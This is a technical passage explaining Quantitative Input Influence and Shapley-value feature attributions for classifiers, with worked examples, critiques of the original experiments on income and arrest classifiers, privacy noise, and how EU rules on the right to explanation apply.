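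### The age-and-income classifier

The classifier that requires old age and a high income is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose half the population is old, half has a high income, and the two are independent. The table shows the probability that each replacement changes the person's decision, followed by the Shapley values.

| Person | Decision | Replace age | Replace income | Replace both | Shapley value of age | Shapley value of income |
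|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low income | No | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Old, high income | Yes | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Old, low income | No | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.125 | 0.375 |

For the young person on a low income, replacing both features produces an old person on a high income a quarter of the time. The feature replaced first adds 0 and the second adds 0.25, so each feature averages 0.125 over the two orders.

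For the old person on a high income, replacing either age or income reverses the decision half the time. Replacing both reverses it unless the new values are again old and high, so the probability is 0.75. The first feature in the order adds 0.5 and the second adds 0.25, so each feature's average is 0.375.

The old person on a low income shows how an input's value can be negative. Replacing her income alone reverses the rejection half the time. If the analyst also replaces her age, she may become young, and the probability of a reversal falls to 0.25. Her old age therefore counted against the rejection, and its value is −0.125.

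By efficiency, each person's values add up to the share of the population that receives the opposite decision. This classifier rejects 75% of people, so the values for a rejected person add up to 0.25 and those for an accepted person to 0.75. Age gets 0.375 for the old person on a high income and only 0.125 for a rejected person because acceptance is less common than rejection, so the difference doesn't mean that age matters three times as much to her decision.

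With two independent features, the Shapley value is also essentially the average of unary QII and MFI. If a feature is replaced first, the other is still intact, and the result is unary QII. If it is replaced second, the other is already random, and the result is the MFI score minus the average output, apart from the sign for a rejected person. Unary QII detects neither feature for the young person on a low income, and MFI detects neither in the product model. The Shapley value detects both features in both cases.

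### Four choices behind every report

Datta and colleagues describe a QII report as the result of four choices.

The analyst chooses the quantity of interest and the intervention, which is the distribution from which the new values come. They usually come from the population, but the analyst can also copy them all from one person. If the young person on a low income asks why the model rejected her and accepted her neighbour, who is old and has a high income, the analyst copies the neighbour's values. Copying both age and income always reverses the decision, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. In the comparison with the whole population, each had a value of 0.125.

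The third choice is the difference measure. Subtraction works if Q is a number. For a model that chooses its output at random, Q may be a probability distribution, and the analyst needs a measure of how much two distributions differ, such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

The fourth choice is the aggregation rule, which combines a feature's effects in different sets. The *Banzhaf index* gives every set equal weight, so when there are many features, it mostly reflects sets containing about half of them. The Shapley value gives equal weight to every set size. The *Deegan-Packel index* uses only minimal sets, which reverse the decision but would not if any member were removed. It gives each minimal set equal credit and divides that credit equally among the set's members.

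To compare them, suppose a rejected applicant would be accepted if the analyst replaced her income with a successful applicant's. Replacing both her age and her job with the successful applicant's would also get her accepted, but replacing only one of the two would not.

| Aggregation | Income | Age | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
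| Deegan-Packel index | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

All three rank income first, but income counts four times as much as age under the Shapley value and only twice as much under the Deegan-Packel index. Datta and colleagues prefer the Shapley value if even small sets of features may have large effects, and the Banzhaf index if large sets are needed. They acknowledge that the choice is partly normative. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) uses the Deegan-Packel index and two related ones to combine minimal sets of features, and notes that the Shapley value would also need sets that are not minimal.

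### Sampling the orders

An exact calculation is impractical unless there are only a few features. The adult data has 13 features, which can form 8,192 sets and be arranged in more than six billion orders. New values could come from any of about 31,000 records. Trying every set with every record would take about 254 million queries to explain one decision.

Sampling reduces this number, because a Shapley value is an average over random orders:

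1. Choose a random order of the features and a random record from the dataset.
2. Start with the applicant's own record and query the model.
3. Following the order, overwrite one feature at a time with the value from the random record, and query the model after each change.
4. Credit each feature with the change in the result at its step.
5. Repeat with new orders and records, and average each feature's credits.

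A credit can range from −1 to 1, which is twice as wide as a range from 0 to 1, so Hoeffding's inequality requires four times as many samples. Sampling 5,004 orders, which takes about 65,000 queries, is enough to estimate all 13 values to within 0.05 with 95% confidence.

An error of 0.05 may be too large, though. If the values for a rejected applicant add up to 0.25, they average less than 0.02 per feature. Reducing the error to 0.01 raises the number of queries to about 1.6 million. That number comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which covers the worst case, and fewer queries will often be enough if most replacements change nothing. For three of the four types of model Datta and colleagues tried, a personal report took less than ten seconds.

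### An earlier measure that made no queries

A measure from 2015 needed less access than QII. Datta, Datta and colleagues, in *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory*, assumed that the analyst has only a dataset with the model's decisions and cannot query the model. Two of the four researchers, Anupam Datta and Yair Zick, also worked on QII. Their measure looks for pairs of records that differ in only one feature and counts how often the decisions differ too:

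χᵢ = Σ |v(a₋ᵢ, b) − v(a)|.

Here v is the decision, a is a record, and (a₋ᵢ, b) is another record in the dataset that is identical to a except that feature i has the value b. The sum runs over all such pairs.

The 2015 paper also contains a stronger argument against additivity than the one about constants. In its setting, symmetry means that renaming a feature's values, such as swapping "male" and "female", must not change any influence. Any measure that satisfies this symmetry axiom, additivity and the dummy axiom must give every feature zero influence.

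The proof starts with a dataset in which only one profile receives a yes and gender has some influence k. By symmetry, gender also has influence k if the yes goes instead to the profile that differs only in gender. In the sum of the two datasets, both profiles receive a yes, so gender makes no difference and its influence must be zero. By additivity, that influence is also 2k, so k is zero. Every dataset is a sum of datasets with a single yes, so every influence is zero.

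The result does not apply to QII, where each player in the game has only two states, replaced and not replaced, and these need not be interchangeable. For their own measure, the researchers used a weaker property instead, which lets them add up influences across separate groups of rejected records if the accepted records are the same, and vice versa.

They tested a version of the measure on Google's display advertising, using 1,200 simulated users with 12 combinations of gender, age range and language. The users received 32,451 advertisements. Overall, language had an influence of 0.141, gender 0.124 and age 0.120. The advertisement for which language had the most influence was in Spanish, and Google showed it only to users who had chosen Spanish.

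This experiment avoided the method's main weakness because the researchers made sure that every combination appeared. An ordinary dataset with many features may contain no two people who differ in exactly one, and then every influence is zero. *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification* (Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick, 2019) reports that this happens with real data. QII solves the problem by creating the missing records and querying the model on them.

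Sliwinski and colleagues propose another solution that makes no queries. To explain the decision about one person, their measure adds up the differences between her record and every other record. Records with the same decision count positively and those with the opposite decision count negatively, with a weight that depends on their distance from hers. This avoids querying the model about impossible people, but it cannot distinguish a feature that the model uses from one that is merely correlated with it. In the hiring example, with women coded as 0 and men as 1, the gender of a rejected woman who cannot lift would score −0.10 if all records had equal weight and +0.05 if the weight fell with the square of the distance. The model does not use gender, and QII correctly gives it an influence of 0.

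### SHAP and commercial use

The best-known method of this kind is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They list QII among three earlier methods that use the Shapley value to explain predictions, and call it "a broader framework that addresses more than feature attributions", since it also covers questions about groups. They treat its sampling procedure for single predictions as equivalent to an earlier method, Shapley sampling values, so QII's main addition was the choice of quantities and interventions.

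SHAP explains a prediction as a sum, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φₙ, where φ₀ is the model's average output and each other term is one feature's contribution. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's surrogate has the same form, and that weighting LIME's samples in a particular way makes the surrogate's coefficients Shapley values. This method, called Kernel SHAP, needs fewer queries than sampling feature orderings.

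The new weighting can change an explanation considerably. For the invented scores of "This is not bad", LIME gave "not" a coefficient of 0.558 and "bad" one of 0.158. Their Shapley values, computed by deleting words, are 0.35 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". These add up to 0.30, the difference between the scores for the full sentence (0.90) and "This is" (0.60). LIME's coefficients do not add up to this difference, but they better describe small changes to the sentence, such as deleting only "bad", which lowers the score.

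SHAP and QII define their games differently. Lundberg and Lee condition on the features in a set, so the set's number is the average output over inputs that share the applicant's values for those features. Because this average is hard to calculate, Kernel SHAP assumes that features are independent and draws values for the other features without regard to those in the set, which amounts to an intervention.

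For one person's prediction, SHAP then gives the same result as QII's Shapley value. SHAP starts with a random record and restores the applicant's features one by one, while QII starts with her record and overwrites them. Every order for one is the reverse of an order for the other, and the Shapley value averages over all orders.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, describe a small difference between the two, because they take QII to draw each new value separately. In the 2016 paper, however, QII draws the values of a set jointly. This can matter. If half the population is old with a high income and the other half is young with a low one, replacing both features jointly reverses the young person's rejection half the time, while separate draws would reverse it only a quarter of the time.

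QII also became part of commercial software. TruEra's product documentation, *Understanding Quantitative Input Influence (QII)*, describes QII values as unbiased estimates of Shapley values. Its example is a loan applicant who wants to know how much her income contributed to her rejection. The values add up to the model's prediction for her minus its average prediction for a set of comparison points, so they depend on which points the user chooses. TruEra lists additivity, the property Datta and colleagues had doubted, among QII's desirable properties. For linear and tree-based models, the software can calculate faster by using the model's structure, but this requires more than black-box access.

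### Which game to play

The axioms determine how to divide the credit once the analyst has defined a game, but not which game to define. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) calls this "the critical question". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) say that the choice of game is often the most consequential one in a Shapley-based explanation. They note that intervention and conditioning give the same game only if the features are independent.

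The hiring model shows how much can depend on it. The table gives explanations for the rejection of a woman who cannot lift, measured against the overall hiring rate of 0.40. In the last row, the data also includes each applicant's title (Mr or Ms), which always matches the recorded gender.

| Game | Lifting ability | Gender | Title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention | −0.40 | 0 | – |
| Conditioning | −0.30 | −0.10 | – |
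| Conditioning, with title added | −0.27 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

Every row satisfies all the axioms. Gender has a value of zero under intervention because the model doesn't use it. Under conditioning, knowing that an applicant is a woman lowers her expected chance of being hired from 0.40 to 0.20, so gender receives part of the credit.

Kumar and colleagues use a redundant feature like the title to show another problem with conditioning. The title adds no information, but including it lowers gender's value by a third and raises the combined value of gender and title. Two fairness audits of the same model could therefore produce different numbers because one dataset has an extra column. Intervention avoids this problem for features that the model ignores, but it may require running the model on unrealistic inputs.

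One reply is that the right game depends on the analyst's question. She should intervene to find out whether the model uses gender, and condition to find out what gender reveals about the likely decision. Kumar and colleagues point out that some researchers value conditioning because it can reveal proxies, such as a neighbourhood that stands in for race. QII can find proxies without conditioning, by measuring each feature's influence on the gap between groups. In the hiring example, it attributes the whole gap to lifting ability.

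Another reply is that an analyst who knows that one feature causes another can consider only the orders in which the cause comes first. This gives up symmetry but can remove the effect of a redundant column. The explanation then depends on how much she knows about the causes, which Kumar and colleagues regard as a serious limitation.

They also raise an objection that applies even when features are independent and the two games coincide. If a model multiplies its features together, and each feature averages zero, every feature receives an equal share of the output, regardless of its value. For inputs of 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5. This is a reasonable way to divide credit, since replacing either input with its average would reduce the output to zero. But it doesn't show which input to change, because adding 1 to the second input raises the output by 10, while adding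 1 to the first raises it by 0.1.

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) rejects Shapley values for explanation. It argues that they can give a non-zero value to an irrelevant feature, or zero to a relevant one, because they include sets of features that should not count. The old person on a low income illustrates the first case. Her low income is enough to guarantee rejection, so her age is irrelevant in that sense, yet its value is −0.125. That value is still correct for random replacements, since her age affects how often they reverse the decision. It misleads only a reader who wants to know which facts were sufficient, and an anchor would be more useful to that reader.

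Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Datta and colleagues' four choices already cover much of what a reader of a QII report needs to know. But an organisation can disclose its choices and still pick the game that suits it. A company accused of discriminating against women would prefer the game in which gender has a value of zero, and its report could still be accurate. A regulator relying on such reports should therefore specify the quantity of interest and the intervention before the company calculates anything.

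## What QII found in an income classifier and an arrest classifier

Datta and colleagues tried QII on two classifiers that they trained themselves. The first predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, which a lender might want to know when assessing applicants. The second predicts whether a person has a history of arrests, which a police force might use to decide whom to visit. The results show what QII can reveal about such models, but they don't show how any bank or police force behaved, because neither classifier was in real use.

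The income classifiers were trained on *adult*, the census dataset that Ribeiro and colleagues also used for anchor-LIME. The arrest classifiers were trained on the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, which followed Americans born between 1980 and 1984. Interviewers first spoke to them when they were 12 to 17, and then every year until 2013. The arrest classifiers used six features: birth year, gender, race, region, history of drug use and history of smoking.

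The researchers used four learning methods. These were logistic regression, which adds up weighted features and turns the total into a probability, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, a single decision tree and an ensemble of many trees. The paper calls the ensemble gradient-boosted trees in one place and a random forest or decision forest in others. These are different methods, so anyone repeating the experiments would have to guess which one was used, although QII works the same way for either.

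### Supplying or withholding gender

For each dataset and learning method, the researchers trained one classifier with gender as an input and one without it. They then compared the QII of gender with several measures of association between gender and the predictions. The table shows one of these measures, the correlation.

| Dataset and learning method | Correlation, gender supplied | Correlation, gender withheld | QII, gender supplied | QII, gender withheld |
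|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.036 | 0 |
| Income, support vector machine | 0.220 | 0.218 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Income, decision tree | 0.213 | 0.215 | 0.023 | 0 |
| Income, ensemble of trees | 0.218 | 0.215 | 0.012 | 0 |
| Arrests, logistic regression | 0.265 | 0.253 | 0.135 | 0 |
| Arrests, support vector machine | 0.247 | 0.260 | 0.149 | 0 |
| Arrests, decision tree | 0.262 | 0.257 | 0.116 | 0 |
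| Arrests, ensemble of trees | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.109 | 0 |

Withholding gender hardly changed the correlation, and in two of the eight cases it rose. A measure of the difference in outcomes between men and women changed more, but it rose in four cases and fell in the other four. An auditor could not tell from any of these numbers whether a classifier used gender.

The QII values here are averages over everyone in the data. For logistic regression on the income data, a QII of 0.036 for gender means that replacing a random person's gender with a randomly drawn one changes the prediction 3.6% of the time. About two-thirds of the people in the *adult* data are men, so the drawn gender differs from the original only about 44% of the time. When it differs, the prediction changes about 8% of the time.

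The zeros follow from the definition of QII, since overwriting gender cannot change the output of a model that does not take it as an input. The experiment adds a comparison with the correlations, which barely reflect a change that QII detects with certainty.

But predictions can still correlate with a feature whose QII is zero. After the researchers withheld gender, the predictions were about as strongly correlated with it as before, because other features, such as marital status, carry much of the same information. A lender could therefore delete the gender column, truthfully report a QII of zero for gender, and still treat men and women almost exactly as it had. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that withholding a protected attribute is not enough to prevent discrimination.

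The QII paper also considers the reverse case, in which a company supplies gender to a model that then ignores it. Technically this is no different from withholding gender, but supplying it might be evidence that the company meant to discriminate. The paper leaves that question to policymakers.

### What widened and narrowed the gaps

To find discrimination through correlated features, the researchers measured each feature's influence on the gap between two groups' rates of positive predictions. The paper defines this influence as the actual gap minus the gap after randomising the feature, so a feature that widens the gap should have a positive influence. The charts and the accompanying text use the opposite sign, so it is clearer to describe how the gap changed when the researchers randomised each feature.

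For the income classifier, randomising marital status narrowed the gap between men and women by 9 percentage points. Randomising sex narrowed it by 7 points, and five other features, including occupation and age, by about 2 points each. Marital status therefore contributed more to the gap than sex, which an auditor would probably have checked first.

The experiment does not establish Datta and colleagues' inference that a classifier that did not use these inputs would be fairer. QII overwrites a feature in a model that is already trained, whereas a model trained without that feature may get the same information from the others. This happened with gender, which still correlated with the predictions after its removal. If a lender deleted marital status and retrained the model, the gap might not change.

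On the same chart, randomising "relationship", which records a person's place in the household, such as "own child", *widened* the gap by 9 points, and the paper does not explain why. One possible reason is that relationship and marital status overlap so much that replacing only one creates contradictory records, such as a husband who has never married. The classifier had no such people in its training data, so its outputs for them could shift the gap in either direction. If so, the figure for marital status is also less reliable than it looks.

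For the arrest classifier, randomising drug history widened the gap between racial groups by 8 points, and randomising smoking history widened it by 5. Randomising any of the other four features made almost no difference. According to the paper's text, randomising most inputs widened the gap, but on its chart only drug history and smoking history had this effect. Drug history is correlated with race, yet using it made the predictions more equal. This can happen if a recorded drug history is more common in the group that the classifier would otherwise flag less often. Banning every feature correlated with race would have removed drug history and could have made the predictions less equal.

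The paper calls the classifier's use of drug history "fairer", but that depends on accepting equal rates as the standard. Its discussion section is more careful and says that QII does not suggest any definition of fairness. It gives the example of SAT scores, which may be a proxy for several protected attributes but which most people accept in American university admissions. QII can measure how much the scores influence decisions, but people must decide whether that influence is acceptable.

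### Discrimination planted on purpose

In another experiment, the researchers added the discrimination themselves, so they knew what QII should find. They gave each person in the data a random ZIP code and chose a share of the ZIP codes where everyone from the protected group automatically received a negative prediction. As they raised this share from none to all, the influence of gender on the income predictions rose almost in a straight line. The influence of marital status fell because it no longer affected predictions for women in those areas.

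QII passed this test, but it was an easy one. Because the ZIP codes were random, the definition implies a nearly straight line. The planted rule also used gender directly. A harder test would have planted a rule that used a proxy, such as a neighbourhood where most residents belong to one group, and checked whether that proxy showed a high influence on the gap.

### Three personal reports

The paper also includes personal reports for three people whose predictions from the ensemble of trees might have surprised them. Each report lists the Shapley value of every feature, which is positive if the feature pushed towards a prediction of high income or arrest and negative if it pushed away from one.

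Mr X is 23, was born in Vietnam and works in craft and repair. He left school after the 11th grade, has never married and lives as a child in his parents' household. The model predicted a low income for him, although he had reported capital gains of $14,344. Only 2.1% of people in the data with gains above $10,000 have low incomes, so he might have suspected that his ethnicity or country of origin was the reason. In his report, marital status, relationship and education counted most against him. Race ranked fourth and country of origin eighth among the 13 features, ordered from most to least favourable, so neither was among the main reasons.

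Mr X's report could settle a suspicion of discrimination, but it would be of little use to him as advice. Datta and colleagues hoped that explanations would show people how to reverse a decision. Mr X is unlikely to marry to improve a credit score, and the report does not show whether marrying would have changed the prediction.

**Mr Y** is a 27-year-old from Mexico who works in farming or fishing. The model also predicted a low income for him, despite capital gains of $41,310. The paper states that his occupation was the most influential factor against him and that his low level of education was "not considered very important", though he might have guessed it was the reason because his education ended at preschool.

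The second claim is doubtful. The dataset records education twice, once as a category and once as a number. On Mr Y's chart, the category is among the three most favourable features, but the number is the second most unfavourable, after occupation. The conclusion depends on which column a person reads. Replacing either column alone also produces a contradictory record, such as a man with a preschool education and 13 on the numerical scale. QII assigns influence to columns, but Mr Y would want to know the influence of his education as a whole. The analyst could have measured this by treating the two columns as one feature and replacing them together.

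**Mr Z** is a black man born in 1984 who lives in the western United States. He has no history of drug use or smoking, both of which are strong indicators of arrest in the data, so he could reasonably expect a negative prediction, but the model predicted that he had been arrested. In his report, race, birth year and gender contributed most to this prediction.

Of the three reports, this one makes the strongest case for QII. Because QII leaves the other features unchanged, it shows that the model was using race itself, not something correlated with it. The researchers had supplied race as an input, so the model could always have used it, but the report shows that race affected this man's classification. They describe the model as inferring that he was likely to engage in criminal activity, but the survey records arrests, which depend on the police as well as on the person arrested.

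Mr Z's report also shows why an audit should not rely on averages. Race was the main factor in the prediction about him, but across everyone in the data it ranked fourth of the six features by average influence, and randomising it changed the gap between racial groups by about 1 point. An auditor who saw only those overall figures could have concluded that race hardly mattered.

Three hand-picked cases can show that such reports are sometimes informative, but not how often. Unlike Ribeiro and colleagues in their work on anchors, the researchers also did not ask anyone to read a report and say what they had learned from it.

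### Running time

The researchers measured how long each calculation took for the income data on an ordinary computer with 4 GB of memory.

| Calculation | Logistic regression | Support vector machine | Decision tree | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on the gap between groups | 0.56 s | 234.93 s | 0.57 s | 0.73 s |
| Average influence | 0.85 s | 322.82 s | 0.77 s | 1.12 s |
| Personal report, Shapley value | 6.85 s | 2,522.3 s | 7.78 s | 9.30 s |
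| Personal report, Banzhaf index | 6.77 s | 2,413.3 s | 7.64 s | 10.34 s |

A personal report took 6.85 seconds for logistic regression and 42 minutes for the support vector machine, which is slow to query because it compares each input with many stored training examples. At these speeds, a lender producing reports for 1,000 rejected applicants would need about two hours with logistic regression and about 29 days with the support vector machine. QII can be applied to any model, but the time each query takes depends on the learning method. Datta and colleagues expected that they could reduce these times considerably.

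Every calculation used 37,000 samples, which the paper says is enough for an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. This is about twice as many as necessary for an average of values between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's bound, as the paper first states it, requires 18,445. The 37,000 comes from a later formula that omits a factor of 2, limiting the chance of an error above ε to 2·exp(−nε²) instead of 2·exp(−2nε²). With 37,000 samples, the correct formula puts that chance at no more than about 0.1%, not 5%.

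For the Shapley values, however, 37,000 samples are too few. Because credits range from −1 to 1, the same guarantee requires 73,778 random orders. If each of the 37,000 samples was one order, the guarantee only limits the error to about 0.014. An error of that size matters little for a feature with a value of 0.3, but it could change the ranking of features that are nearly equal.

### Privacy, and why small groups need more noise

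A report about one person also depends on other people's records, because QII takes the replacement values from those records. In principle, a reader could learn something about those people from the published numbers. The researchers prevent this with *differential privacy*, which means adding enough random noise that the published result would be almost equally likely if any one person's record were different.

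The amount of noise depends on the *sensitivity* of the result, which is the most it can change when one record changes. The *adult* data has 32,561 records, so in a personal report one record can shift a feature's influence by at most 1/32,561, or about 0.00003, and a Shapley value by at most twice that. Hiding such a small change takes far too little noise to affect how anyone reads the report.

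The gap between groups is more sensitive, because each group's rate is an average over its own members. One person can change the rate by 0.01 in a group of 100, compared with 0.0001 in a group of 10,000. The paper gives the sensitivity as 2/n, where n is the size of the smaller group. The noise has to grow in proportion to the sensitivity.

To see how much this reduces accuracy, the researchers treated a result as no longer useful if the noise exceeded 0.005. The table compares how often they say this would happen with how often their sensitivity formula implies it would. Both figures use a privacy parameter of 1. The group names come from the dataset.

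| Group | Records | Noise above 0.005, as reported | Noise above 0.005, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 10,771 | almost never | almost never |
| Black | 3,124 | almost never | 0.04% |
| Asian-Pac-Islander | 1,039 | 0.006% | 7% |
| Amer-Indian-Eskimo | 311 | 8% | 46% |
| Other | 271 | 13% | 51% |

The reported figures seem too low for the smaller groups. With the noise that the formula requires, the result for the smallest group would fail the researchers' test about half the time. But that test is strict, and an influence as large as that of marital status on the income gap would still be visible, since the noise would exceed 0.05 only about once in 900 cases. An auditor would lose the ability to detect small influences on small minorities.

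The privacy calculation also treats the classifier as fixed, so the guarantee does not cover anything the classifier itself reveals about its training data. The figures are for one published number, and each further number calculated from the same records weakens the guarantee. This could matter to a lender that sends a report to every rejected applicant.

### Whether such a report would satisfy the law

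People in the European Union already have a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The leading case is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025). A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK asked how the company had reached its assessment. The company replied that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit. According to the Vienna court that heard the case, the assessment actually used had rated her as not creditworthy. An expert the court appointed thought the company should disclose the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about her, and a list of other scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the answer.

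The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a person like CK "a genuine right to an explanation". The company must explain concisely and intelligibly the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if the system is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty.

The judgment also suggests that a court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. QII measures something close to this by changing an input to the real model and recording what happens. This gives it an advantage over LIME, whose coefficients describe a surrogate that imitates the model rather than the procedure "actually applied".

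However, a list of the Shapley values that QII reports would meet this standard poorly, and the results of individual queries are more useful for a legal explanation. A value of −0.2 for marital status is an average over many random combinations of changes, so Mr X cannot learn from it whether the model would have predicted a high income for him if he had been married. The analyst can find that out with a single query. For the many people in the *adult* data whose prediction no single feature could change, the explanation would have to describe changes to two or more features.

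The judgment requires that the person be able to tell which of her personal data the company used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also understand how the company used them, although the press release is not binding. If a feature has a non-zero influence on her prediction, that is good evidence that the model used it. But she cannot learn from QII where the company got its data or what the phone operator did with the score.

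CK's case also shows that a company may send an explanation that does not match its decision. A customer cannot check a QII report herself because she has no access to the model. If the company claims that a full answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. If the authority could also query the model, it could repeat the QII calculation.

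The GDPR right to an explanation covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that, under a 2023 ruling, a credit score from another company counts as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If a loan officer makes a real decision of her own with the model's help, the applicant may not have this right.

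Article 86 of the EU's AI Act is also meant for decisions of this kind. The current text is on the *Article 86* page of the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The article applies when an organisation uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. QII could help to identify the main elements, but no method that only queries the model can determine the system's role, because that depends on what the staff did with the output.

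It is less clear when people can start using this right. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Austrian social ministry gives in *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025). The AI Omnibus, an amending law published in July 2026, kept that date but postponed other parts of the Act. These include the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS, in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the systems listed in Annex III, the ones Article 86 covers. An organisation could argue that, until then, none of its systems is legally high-risk, so it owes no explanation under Article 86.

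Opinions differ on how much the new right will achieve. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, published a contribution predicting that the practical effect will be limited, because the GDPR already provides an equivalent right and Article 86 covers only high-risk systems. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. For now, a person refused credit by a fully automated system would do better to rely on the GDPR and the judgment in CK's case.

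## Why no learning method is assumed, and what is assumed instead

To repeat a company's QII calculation, a supervisory authority must be able to query the company's model, but it does not need to know how the company trained it. The same is true of MFI and both methods called ALIME. The authority also needs a rule for drawing inputs and usually some data, along with a few other things. The company could have chosen all of these differently, and some of the choices can reverse the answer to a question such as whether gender mattered.

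### Only the outputs enter

In all four methods, the analyst draws inputs z₁, …, zₘ, queries the model to get f(z₁), …, f(zₘ), and summarises the outputs. Anchor-LIME computes the share of samples that keep the original prediction, autoencoder ALIME fits a weighted regression, MFI takes an average, and QII takes the difference between two averages.

The analyst uses no information about the model in these steps except its outputs. Suppose f is a decision tree, g is a neural network, and both return the same output for every input. If the analyst sends both models the same samples, she gets the same outputs and therefore the same explanation. This holds even for anchor-LIME, which uses early outputs to decide where to sample next, because identical early outputs lead to the same next samples. The learning method can affect an explanation only by changing the function that the model computes.

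Researchers call this property *implementation invariance*, and Sarpong and Commey use it as one of their axioms for comparing explanation methods. In a footnote to *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum call the axiom "pointless" if it refers to functions rather than algorithms. That is true for methods like QII, which always satisfy it, since the axiom only excludes methods that look inside the model.

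The model does have to meet three conditions. It has to stay the same while the analyst queries it, and it may not if its owner retrains it every night. It has to accept any combination of features she sends. It also has to be fast enough, because a method that applies to every model can still be impractical for a slow one, as QII nearly was for the support vector machine.

### Methods that look inside

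*Integrated gradients*, a method for neural networks, starts from a baseline input x′, such as an all-black image. It moves in a straight line to the input x and adds up how steeply the output changes along the way. Feature i receives

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα,

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. Two networks that compute the same function have the same derivatives, so this method is implementation-invariant too. But, like SmoothGrad, it fails on a decision tree. The derivative is zero almost everywhere, so every feature receives 0, even if the tree rejects the baseline and accepts x.

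Other methods depend on the model's structure as well as the function it computes. One is Tree SHAP, a fast version of SHAP for tree models. When a feature's value is unknown, the original form of Tree SHAP follows both branches of a split on that feature and weights them by the number of training records in each, so the result can depend on the order of the splits.

For example, consider a classifier that accepts only people who are old and have a high income. Suppose 40% of people meet both conditions, 40% meet neither, 10% are old without a high income, and 10% have a high income but aren't old. A decision tree can split on age first or on income first and make exactly the same decisions. The table explains why the classifier accepts an old person with a high income.

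| Explanation | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Tree SHAP, tree that splits on age first | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Tree SHAP, tree that splits on income first | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| QII's Shapley value, either tree | 0.30 | 0.30 |

In the first tree, knowing only that the person is old leads to a branch where 80% of the records have a high income, so the expected output is 0.8. Knowing only that she has a high income does not determine which branch to take at the first split, so Tree SHAP gives both branches equal weight and the expected output is 0.5. Age therefore gets more of the credit in the first tree, and income gets more in the second.

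Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, saw this effect in a random forest. Trees tend to split on the most predictive features first, and Tree SHAP favours features used in early splits. According to Janzing and colleagues, the tree explainer in the SHAP software has since been changed.

Methods that use only outputs avoid this problem, but they cannot show which internal steps produced a decision. For example, one hiring program might check whether the applicant can lift heavy weights, while another first sends men and women to separate branches and then applies the same lifting test in both. The two programs make the same decision about every applicant, so all four methods explain them in the same way. A lawyer who read the code would want to know why the second program separates applicants by gender, and a developer would worry that someone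 might later change the test in only one branch. Finding this kind of internal difference requires reading the code or, for a neural network, studying its internal parts. Sarpong and Commey treat the study of a network's internal parts as a separate and complementary field.

### What the analyst has to supply

The table lists what each method needs in place of knowledge about the learning method. All four also need features that a person can understand. If a text model receives 768 numbers for each sentence, the analyst can calculate the influence of each number, but the results won't explain much.

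| Method | Data | How the analyst draws inputs | Output used | Also needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor-LIME | Real records, images or texts | Keep the features in the rule and take the rest from other inputs | Class label | Possible conditions for the rule |
| Autoencoder ALIME | Training records or similar ones | Draw random points and keep those near the input | Score | An autoencoder, which supplies the distance |
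| MFI | None, if she can generate inputs | Draw random inputs that share one feature's value | Score or label | For kernel MFI, two measures of similarity |
| QII | Records that represent the population | Overwrite features with values from a random record | Score or label | A quantity of interest and, for questions about groups, each person's group |

A class label is enough for anchor-LIME but would work poorly for ALIME's regression. If the model rejects every applicant near the one in question, all the labels are the same and every coefficient is zero. Scores would still show which changes bring an applicant closer to acceptance.

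The data matters because it determines the comparison. Datta and colleagues have no access to the distribution that generated their data, so they use the dataset as an estimate of it. If a lender's records include only people who passed an earlier screening, QII measures influence among those people, not among all applicants.

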